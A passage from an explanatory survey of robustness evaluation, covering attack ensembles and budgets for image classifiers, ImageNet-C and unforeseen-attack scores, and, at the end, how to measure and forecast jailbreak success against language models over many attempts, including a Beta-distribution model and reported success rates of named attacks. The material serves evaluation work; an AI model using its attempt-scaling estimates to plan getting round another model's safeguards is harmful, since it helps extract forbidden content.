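| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) | cross-entropy loss instead of DLR |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | cross-entropy loss instead of DLR |

More random starts usually make an attack stronger. In the first row they made it much weaker, because the attack used up its 2,000 passes on larger values of ε before reaching smaller ones. The low score therefore depends on that limit, and the same code might do well without it. A tester who writes only "we used APGD" leaves out settings, such as the number of random starts and the pass limit, that can matter more than the choice of attack.

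The comparison turned up several programming errors. One attack in the Foolbox library also failed the large-budget check described earlier, succeeding on only 43% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ even with no limit on ε.

### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Cinà and colleagues score each attack separately. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks into ensembles and works out how many queries to give each one. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model, so an ordinary gradient step uses two queries.

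The researchers used 17 models to build the ensembles. They ran every attack on these models for up to 1,000 queries per image and recorded the smallest distance after every ten. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm algorithms, with extra runs from random starting points or towards particular wrong classes. From these records they could calculate what any division of the queries would have achieved, without attacking the models again. A greedy procedure then chose the division:

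1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider raising one attack's share to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000, and calculate how much the ensemble's average optimality would rise per added query.
3. Make the change with the largest rise per query.
4. Repeat until the total is used up or no change helps.

If 200 queries for one attack would raise average optimality by 4 percentage points, and 1,000 for another would raise it by 6, the procedure picks the first. The first attack gains 0.02 points per query, while the second gains 0.006. This method may miss a better combination, but there are far too many ways to divide the queries among attacks to try them all.

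The procedure produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image for each norm. Every larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can stop at 4,000 and resume later. The queries are divided very unequally among the attacks. The variants of σ-zero receive 8,500 of the 12,000 queries under ℓ0, while the FMN attack receives only 300 under ℓ1.

The researchers then tested the ensembles on 13 held-out models. With the other 17, this made 30 models (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), each tested on 1,000 images. The table gives the average optimality on the held-out models.

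| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% |

Tripling the number of queries improves attacks very little under ℓ∞, probably because researchers have worked on attacks for that norm the longest. Under ℓ1, it can change a single model's measured robustness noticeably. One ImageNet network had 35.2% robust accuracy at the reference budget after 4,000 queries and 32.0% after 12,000.

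Average optimality on the 13 held-out models was within 0.4 points of the average on the 17 models used to choose the division of queries, so that division seems to suit other models too. However, seven of the held-out models each share a source and dataset with one of the 17, so they may have similar weaknesses, which makes this check slightly weaker.

### The ensembles and AutoAttack

To compare whole curves, the researchers ran AutoAttack at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at the reference budgets alone, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. These are the results for the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models:

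| Norm | Ensemble at least as strong over the whole curve | Ensemble at least as strong at the reference ε | Average robust accuracy at the reference ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 models | 10 models | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 models | 13 models | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 models | 5 models | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles do best under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy at the reference budget and the ensemble left 15.5%. The 4,000-query ensemble was already at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models there.

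AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the ℓ∞ reference budget, which most leaderboard entries use. It also needs fewer queries for that single measurement. It used between 192 and 6,691 per image on the held-out models under ℓ∞, since it stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds. The ensemble uses its 12,000 queries to measure the entire curve, and its designers divided them based on the average over all budgets, which puts it at a disadvantage at any single budget.

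Some of the ensemble's whole-curve advantage may come from the straight lines drawn between AutoAttack's ten points. AutoAttack looks weaker than it is where its true curve falls below a line, and stronger where the curve rises above it. Differences in optimality under ℓ∞ were mostly below one percentage point, so this error could account for some of the ensemble's wins. It is less likely to explain the result for the ImageNet network above, where the ℓ2 optimality was 93.67% for AutoAttack and 98.42% for the ensemble.

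More seriously, the pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients. A defence that masks its gradients could have a high curve at every budget and still be easy to break. AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Until someone adds a similar attack to the pool, a tester should run one separately.

The query totals also leave out the computation used to build the ensembles, which required running the whole pool on the reference models. Users of the published ensembles don't have to repeat this step, but anyone who adds a new attack has to run it on all those models.

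### How far rankings move

The researchers ranked the models by AutoAttack score at each of the ten budgets to see how much rankings depend on ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

Many of these changes in rank may be unimportant. At the ℓ2 reference budget, five CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of under two points could move one of them four places. At very small budgets, the order mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. Under ℓ∞, the researchers found that only one pair of models reversed order beyond the reference budget.

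Some reversals are substantial, however. The model labelled C19 leads C9 by 71.1% to 58.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but C9 leads at larger budgets. C9's developers trained it against three norms at once, while C19's developers used only ℓ∞.

Changing the norm affects scores even more than changing ε. The next table gives AutoAttack results for four CIFAR-10 models at the reference budgets.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
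|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

C4 is among the best models under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but would be a poor choice against an attacker who makes large changes to a few pixels. A complete ℓ∞ curve would not have revealed this, so a tester needs a separate curve for each norm.

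### One score for the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* also ranks defences without choosing an ε. It defines a hypothetical ideal defence by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the group achieved. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal defence's curve.

For models A and B above, the larger distances are 0, 7, 9, 9, 9, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 24, which average 12.0. Model A's DOI is 8.7/12.0 = 72.5%, and model B's is 10.2/12.0 = 85%. Adding a third model with some larger distances would lower both scores, even though A and B had not changed. A DOI is therefore meaningful only together with the list of models used to compute it.

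Dividing every model's area by the same number would not change the order of models A and B. Ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by average distance and has the same drawbacks. It gives equal weight to every part of the range, including budgets so large that people would no longer agree with the original label.

This affects the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking under ℓ∞, where C6 comes first with a DOI of 87.7%, ahead of C4 with 83.8%. At 8/255, C4 is slightly better, with 67.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack against 66.5% for C6, so C6's lead comes from other budgets. If much of that lead comes from budgets above 8/255, it may be of little value, since attacks at 8/255 already make some CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. A buyer with a specific attacker in mind should read the curve at the budgets that attacker can reach.

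A practical advantage of the index is that longer searches hardly change the ranking. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

### Rejecting a model early

More queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it, because further searching can only find smaller harmful changes. A developer who has tested an established model with 12,000 queries can therefore start by testing a new one with 4,000, on the same images and under the same norm. If the new model's curve is already below the established model's everywhere, the developer can stop, because another 8,000 queries cannot raise it.

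In the researchers' example, C9's accuracy after 4,000 queries was below C6's after 12,000 at every ℓ∞ budget. Rejecting C9 at that point saves two-thirds of the queries. But the decision applies only to ℓ∞. At the ℓ1 reference budget, C9 kept 40.3% accuracy after 12,000 queries, while C6 kept only 7.8%.

The rule guarantees how the two measured curves would compare after equal effort. This is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that the rejected model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the rejected model's. That is unlikely with a gap as large as the one between C6 and C9, unless the established model masks its gradients.

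There is no matching rule for accepting a model early, because the new model's curve may be higher after 4,000 queries and still fall below the other one later.

### Predicting which scores will fall

Huang and colleagues try to predict such falls at a fixed ε from the records of a short attack. Their best predictor, which they call drift, is the warning sign described in the opening section.

Drift is one of three "margin-drop coordinates" calculated for each image. M is the model's margin on the unaltered image. L is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for a change of size ε. D₁ is the fall after one step, and Dₖ is the fall after k steps.

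- slack: λ = M/L
- shortfall: κ = (L − D₁)/L
- drift: ρ = (Dₖ − D₁)/L

Together they give the margin that remains after the attack:

(M − Dₖ)/L = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

Suppose the margin is 6, the gradient predicts a fall of 4, one step achieves 3 and ten steps achieve 5. Then λ = 1.5, κ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5. The remaining margin is 0.25 of the predicted fall, so the model still classifies the image correctly. If 200 steps achieve a fall of 6.4, drift (ρ) rises to 0.85 and the remaining margin drops to −0.1, so the model misclassifies the image. Slack and shortfall don't depend on the number of steps, so a longer attack can turn a pass into a failure only by increasing drift.

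A high shortfall and a high drift can cancel out, so the short test's score is a poor guide. Two of the 42 image models in the study, DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny, had almost the same difference between drift and shortfall after ten steps, but with 200 steps SwinV2-Tiny lost 37.4 points more than DINO ViT-S/16.

A tester can use drift to decide which models to test for longer. If the tester could run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the 42 models and chose those with the highest drift, all 11 would be among the 17 that lost at least 20 points, though the other six would go unnoticed. Choosing the 11 models with the best scores on the short test would find five of the 17, and choosing at random would find four or five.

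The rank correlation between drift and later losses was 0.811 in the main test, 0.882 on a further 11 models and 0.819 under ℓ∞. The 95% confidence interval for the main result is wide, from 0.42 to 0.95, because many of the 42 models belong to the same few families.

Drift also gives some indication of how steeply a robustness curve will fall. On 40 of the models, Huang and colleagues measured drift at one ℓ2 budget and checked what share of the surviving images failed at a larger one. Over ten pairs of budgets between 0.10 and 0.40, the correlation between drift and that share averaged 0.615. This is strong enough to help a tester decide where to measure next, but not to replace the measurement.

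The method works less well as ε grows. Under ℓ∞, the correlation between drift and later losses fell from 0.842 at ε = 0.25/255 to 0.388 at 1/255. At the larger budget, the typical model still classified only about 6% of its images correctly after ten steps, so few remained to be lost. These budgets are much smaller than 8/255 because most of the 42 models were undefended.

Huang and colleagues also tested four defended models at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. None lost accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, so there was no loss for drift to predict. Drift might still be useful for defended models at larger budgets, where longer searches do find more errors, but Huang and colleagues have not yet tested it on a broad group of such models.

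## ImageNet-C and attacks not seen in training

A robustness curve covers many budgets but only one kind of change. Fog or heavy file compression can alter a photograph by far more than 8/255 and still leave it easy for people to recognise. ImageNet-C tests a model on such changes at fixed strengths, without searching for the most harmful version. Tests with unforeseen attacks do search for it, using kinds of change that the developer did not train against.

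### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset made by applying 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation images.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
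| digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each program runs at five severities, which range from "negligible to pulverizing", so every image has 75 damaged versions. The same severity is not equally hard for every corruption. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The score allows for this by comparing a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

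CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model / [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its individual values range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

An average can hide a much larger gap than that. Here are two invented models and only four corruptions, with error rates averaged over the severities:

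| Corruption | AlexNet error | Model A error | Model A CE | Model B error | Model B CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 90% | 63% | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| blur | 80% | 56% | 70% | 48% | 60% |
| fog | 80% | 56% | 70% | 92% | 115% |
| brightness | 60% | 42% | 70% | 33% | 55% |
| mean | | | 70% | | 70% |

Models A and B have the same mCE. Model B is better on three of the four corruptions, but it labels only 8% of foggy images correctly, against 44% for model A. Anyone choosing a model for a car would want to know about that difference in fog.

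Dividing by AlexNet's errors also makes the same reduction in errors count more for corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. In the example, making ten fewer errors per 100 images lowers the CE by about 17 points for brightness but only 11 for noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 CEs equally. A tester who knows that JPEG compression is common in an application and frosted glass is rare can calculate a weighted average instead.

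A low mCE may reflect high accuracy on uncorrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's error on those images. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but its relative mCE is 105.0% because it loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had hardly changed corruption robustness itself.

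### Overfitting to the suite

A developer could get a good score by training on the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and supply four extra corruptions for tuning, such as speckle noise and rain or mud on the lens. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that leaving the exact test corruptions out of training is not enough to prevent this. They studied data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training data. Some of their models trained on shifted copies of an image laid over one another, which look rather like a blur. These models did much better on motion blur without having trained on it, while models trained on colour changes did not improve.

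To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each alteration shifted an image's features inside a neural network. Let f(a) be the average shift caused by augmentation a. The distance between a training method and a corruption c is then

min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖₂

They took the nearest sample because a network needs only a few similar training images to learn to handle a corruption. They trained CIFAR-10 models with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the distance to the nearest sample and the error rate was above 0.6.

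They then wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and settled on the selection method before looking at the augmentation methods' results.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
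| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, performs about as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, where they improve on ordinary training by 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the new corruptions, the improvements shrink to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian and 5.3 for AugMix. The new corruptions are not harder in general, since five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation had error rates between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on them than on ImageNet-C.

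Results on the second suite depend just as much on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have scored almost the same as ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions as one would any other data, using one group for tuning and holding back a dissimilar group for the final test. They consider the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

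ImageNet-C may also make models look less robust than they are. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that the model cannot adapt during the test, even when it meets the same corruption many times. A camera in fog stays in fog for a while, so a system that adjusts as it runs could do better in use than on the benchmark.

### Do the gains carry over to new photographs?

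Corruption suites are useful partly because they may predict how a model handles natural changes, such as different lighting or unusual viewpoints. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some of the test sets, including ImageNetV2, contained only unmodified images. Some of the same researchers had collected ImageNetV2 earlier by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

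More accurate models usually do better on any new test set, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve β to 78 models without any special robustness training. For a given accuracy on the standard test, β gives the accuracy to expect on the new one. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

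In one example, a model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test images to 75% on new images, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models with those standard accuracies usually reach 68% and 80% on the new images. The first model is 7 points above the usual level, so its effective robustness is +7 points. The second is 4 points below, so its effective robustness is −4 points, although it is still more accurate than the first on the new images.

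Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for PGD attacks the correlation was −0.05. Most training methods meant to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. Much larger training sets sometimes helped, but at best they reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

A high ρ can also be misleading. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary images that their expected accuracy on the frames was low too. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second figure, relative robustness, which is how much the training changes a model's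 accuracy on the new test set.

The low correlations apply to averages over many corruptions, and robustness to artificial changes sometimes carries over to natural ones. DeepAugment with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the artificial changes look like the natural ones, which would explain why studies with different test sets disagree. They did not test this on natural images.

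### Attacks the developer did not train on

Adversarial training has a similar weakness, since a model trained to resist attacks under one norm often fails against attacks under another. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to attacks outside the usual norms. Its Snow attack, for example, uses gradients to choose the brightness and direction of snowflakes. The resulting flakes are fainter than heavy random snow but cause more errors.

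Each attack has its own budget ε, and the numbers are not comparable. For Elastic, which warps the image, ε goes up to 16, while for Fog it goes up to 8,192. Kang and colleagues calibrated the budgets by how well a model can do when its developer knows the attack:

1. For attack A, train networks against A at a series of sizes, each double the last. The smallest size hardly affects a trained network. The largest either pushes its accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
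2. At each size ε, record the best accuracy that any of these networks reaches against A. This is the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε).
3. Choose the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack, which run from 84.6% down to 12.9%.

The score for a model against attack A is its Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR):

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

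Acc is the tested model's accuracy. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against the attack.

For Elastic, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which total 402.3. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 40, 15, 0 and 0 totals 205, so its UAR is 100 × 205/402.3, or about 51. If only the two smallest sizes were used, it would score 89 and seem nearly as good as a model trained for the attack, but with only the two largest it would score 0. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the method, warns that too narrow a range of sizes can reverse a conclusion about robustness.

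The main score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor, which covers the image with patterned noise. These are some of the results on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with ℓ∞ training budgets in colour levels:

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | UAR against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
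| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would favor the network trained at ε = 16, although the one trained at ε = 4 does better against the six other attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images may explain part of the fall in mUAR, but not all of it, because the ℓ2 network is only slightly more accurate on those images and has a much higher mUAR. Training against both norms at once took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR only to 50.9.

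#### What calibration leaves open

Calibration makes attacks with unrelated units roughly similar in difficulty, and it stops testers from choosing only the sizes at which a model looks good. Difficulty still varies between attacks. At the largest size, a network trained against Fog classifies 64.7% of images correctly, while one trained against JPEG classifies 1.1% correctly.

Two equally difficult attacks may not be equally likely or equally visible. The ATA values also depend on the network and the training method, so better training would change the scale. Kang and colleagues aimed each attack at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so an attacker with no preferred label could probably do more damage.

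Later users can lose the benefit of calibration too. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses only one of the calibrated sizes per dataset. For ImageNet this is the second smallest, at which trained networks still reach about 80% accuracy or more. The attacks are also unforeseen only while developers leave them out of training, which is harder to ensure once the code is public.

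### Averages and worst cases across kinds of change

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in the October 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, replaced UAR with a simpler score, UA2. They use eight main attacks, each at one fixed strength, and have people check that the altered images keep their meaning. The score is a plain average:

UA2 = [Acc(A₁) + … + Acc(A₈)] / 8

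The score is no longer divided by the accuracy of a model trained against each attack. This makes it easier to calculate, but an attack that is too weak or too strong now shifts the score directly.

UA2 measures the worst case that the search finds within each kind of change, then averages across kinds. The scores in use differ in which of these steps they average:

| Score | Within one kind of change | Across kinds |
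|---|---|---|
| mCE | average over set severities | average |
| UAR and UA2 | worst version the attack finds | average |
| attack ensemble | worst version the attacks find | worst, image by image |

An average across kinds suits changes that happen by chance. It also suits a population of attackers who each know one method. A single attacker who can choose between snow and warping will use whichever works, so the average is too generous. The results from Kaufmann and colleagues show how much the choice matters:

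| Model | UA2 (average of eight) | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, pretrained on a large scale without labels | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |

ConvNeXt-base is within six points of DINOv2 on average but has almost no protection against Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured shapes. Even the last column is only an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who can choose the attack for each image, since other attacks may succeed on some images where the most damaging one fails.

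One attack with an excessive budget can reduce every model's worst-case score to zero and make the comparison useless, so calibrating budgets carefully matters more for a worst-case score than for an average. A tester can avoid choosing between the two scores by publishing the accuracy under each attack and the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all of them.

A training method's average result over random versions of a change can also be very different from its result on the worst version a search finds. DeepAugment with AugMix had by far the lowest error in the ImageNet-C table above, but a ResNet-50 trained that way has a UA2 of 1.8%, about the same as with ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ImageNet-C results correlate with results on the unoptimised versions of their attacks. When the attacks search for the worst version, the results are more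 like those of ordinary norm-based attacks.

A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still help against everyday disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken, and found that it made a network's predictions about 40% less likely to flip under small changes such as a slight tilt.

### Vision-language models

Recent studies apply the same kinds of corruption to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds these models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain such images. If so, ImageNet-C's rule against training on the test corruptions is hard to enforce for models trained on images from across the web. The paper therefore concentrates on corruptions that do more harm, including noise, motion blur and snow.

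Changes outside the original list can be more damaging. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports as its main finding that models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, which means recalculating the pixels, as when someone resizes a picture. ImageNet-C includes pixelation and elastic stretching but not rotation, so a good score on it would be little evidence of how well a model handles a slightly crooked scanned page.

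*Losing the Plot* (2025) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Pro 2.5, on charts altered with ten types of corruption and four ways of covering part of the chart. It found that noise and covering consistently lowered accuracy. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result may not apply to current products.

Accuracy alone can hide instability in these tests. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' predictions less reliable. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a slight blur then turns six right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Accuracy rises to 62%, although 14 answers have changed. Sui and colleagues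 selected questions whose answers are sensitive to corruption, so their test is better for diagnosing failures than for estimating how often they occur.

Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of robustness to image corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. It also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models, which match images with text, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

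Developers still use the four original categories to show that a new training method works. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions at severities 3 and 5, and its method beats the baseline for every model and corruption at severity 5. Gains across all four categories are better evidence than a gain on noise alone, but testing on corruptions unlike these four, such as the set Mintun and colleagues built, would be a stricter check.

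## Language models: counting attempts

Testers of language models usually leave the text unrestricted and limit the attacker's effort, which they count in attempts, model queries or computing time. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which has to stay close to an original photograph, an attempt to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no original text and can use anything a person can type. Similarity thresholds suit tests that alter a film review while keeping its meaning, but here they would rule out most of what a real user could send.

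In most image tests, a longer search only makes the measurement more accurate. For a public chatbot, the number of attempts is part of the threat model, since a casual user might try three times and an automated program three thousand. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. RobustBench excludes image classifiers with random outputs, but such outputs are normal for language models, so a test has to estimate the probability that the model will answer.

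Success is also harder to recognise. A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but a grader has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it is harmful. The grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes.

Tests cover two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and another person's AI agent may follow them when it reads the text.

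### Success at N attempts

The attack success rate for jailbreaks is normally the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attacker gets a harmful answer. Success at N attempts counts a request if at least one of N attempts works. If θᵢ is the chance that one attempt at request i succeeds, and the attempts are independent,

S(N) = average over requests i of [1 − (1 − θᵢ)^N]

Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. All 100 attempts at a request fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so S(100) is about 63%. For a second model, suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance on each attempt and the rest have none. S(1) is again 1% (a tenth of 10%), but S(100) is only about 10%, because nearly all the vulnerable requests, and no others, have succeeded by then.

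| Chance per attempt | S(1) | S(10) | S(100) | S(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10% for one request in ten, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who measures only S(1) cannot tell these models apart. For any given S(1), S(N) is highest when the chances are equal, so the calculation in the first row gives an upper bound on S(N), not a forecast.

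The ranking of attacks can also change as N grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. At one attempt, a simple method called text augmentation did worse than ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained model. By 15 attempts, text augmentation was ahead, and at 1,000 it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

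### Predicting success at large N

Making thousands of attempts at every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict S(N) from a smaller number. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance θ and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a chance close to zero. Each attempt is then a Bernoulli trial, meaning that it either succeeds or fails, and averaging (1 − θ)^N over the distribution gives

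1 − S(N) = [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N, the formula is close to a power law:

1 − S(N) ≈ c · N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the share of unbroken requests by about 10^(−α). About 32% of them remain unbroken if α is 0.5, and about 63% if α is 0.2. Progress slows because the easy requests succeed first and leave the hard ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average chance is 1%, as in the table, but S(100) is 43% and S(1,000) is 78%. Hughes and colleagues had found a similar pattern by experiment in 2024, and the Beta model offers an explanation.

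To use the model, a tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. A program then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best needs only α and the measured S(n):

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

If S(100) is 60% and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%.

A simpler method would substitute each request's observed success rate into the definition of S(N), but this gives wrong results for requests that never succeeded in the sample. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of failing all 100 attempts. The simpler method would then treat success as impossible, although the request would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

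Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models and two graders. They predicted S(1,000) from 100 attempts per request and compared it with the measured value. These are four of the 12 combinations, all with the same grader:

| Attack and model | Measured S(1,000) | Simple method | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
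| text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta model and 12.04 for the simple method. The Beta model's largest error was about six points. In half the combinations the measured figure was above 97%, so the test is weaker evidence about models that are hard to break. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the Beta model's average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

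#### Attempts needed to reach a target rate

A developer may prefer to ask how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on, say, 95% of requests. Solving the formula for N gives the number needed for a target rate τ:

N(τ) ≈ n · [(1 − S(n)) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

In the example with S(100) = 60% and α = 0.4, reaching 95% takes about 18,100 attempts per request, compared with 6,400 if α were 0.5. The same change in α raises the predicted S(1,000) only from 84% to 87%, so the required number of attempts is much more sensitive to an error in α than the predicted success rate is. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller α requires more attempts, although they comment that a small α makes the required number modest.

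They report three tests of this measure, each using 200 attempts per request. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are good estimates, but none of the measured numbers was far above the 200 attempts already made. I would have much less confidence in a prediction of 18,100 from 100 attempts.

#### Where the model may fail

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so S(N) always approaches 100% eventually. Some requests may be unbreakable, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share π of requests has no chance at all:

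S(N) ≈ (1 − π) · [1 − c · N^(−α)]

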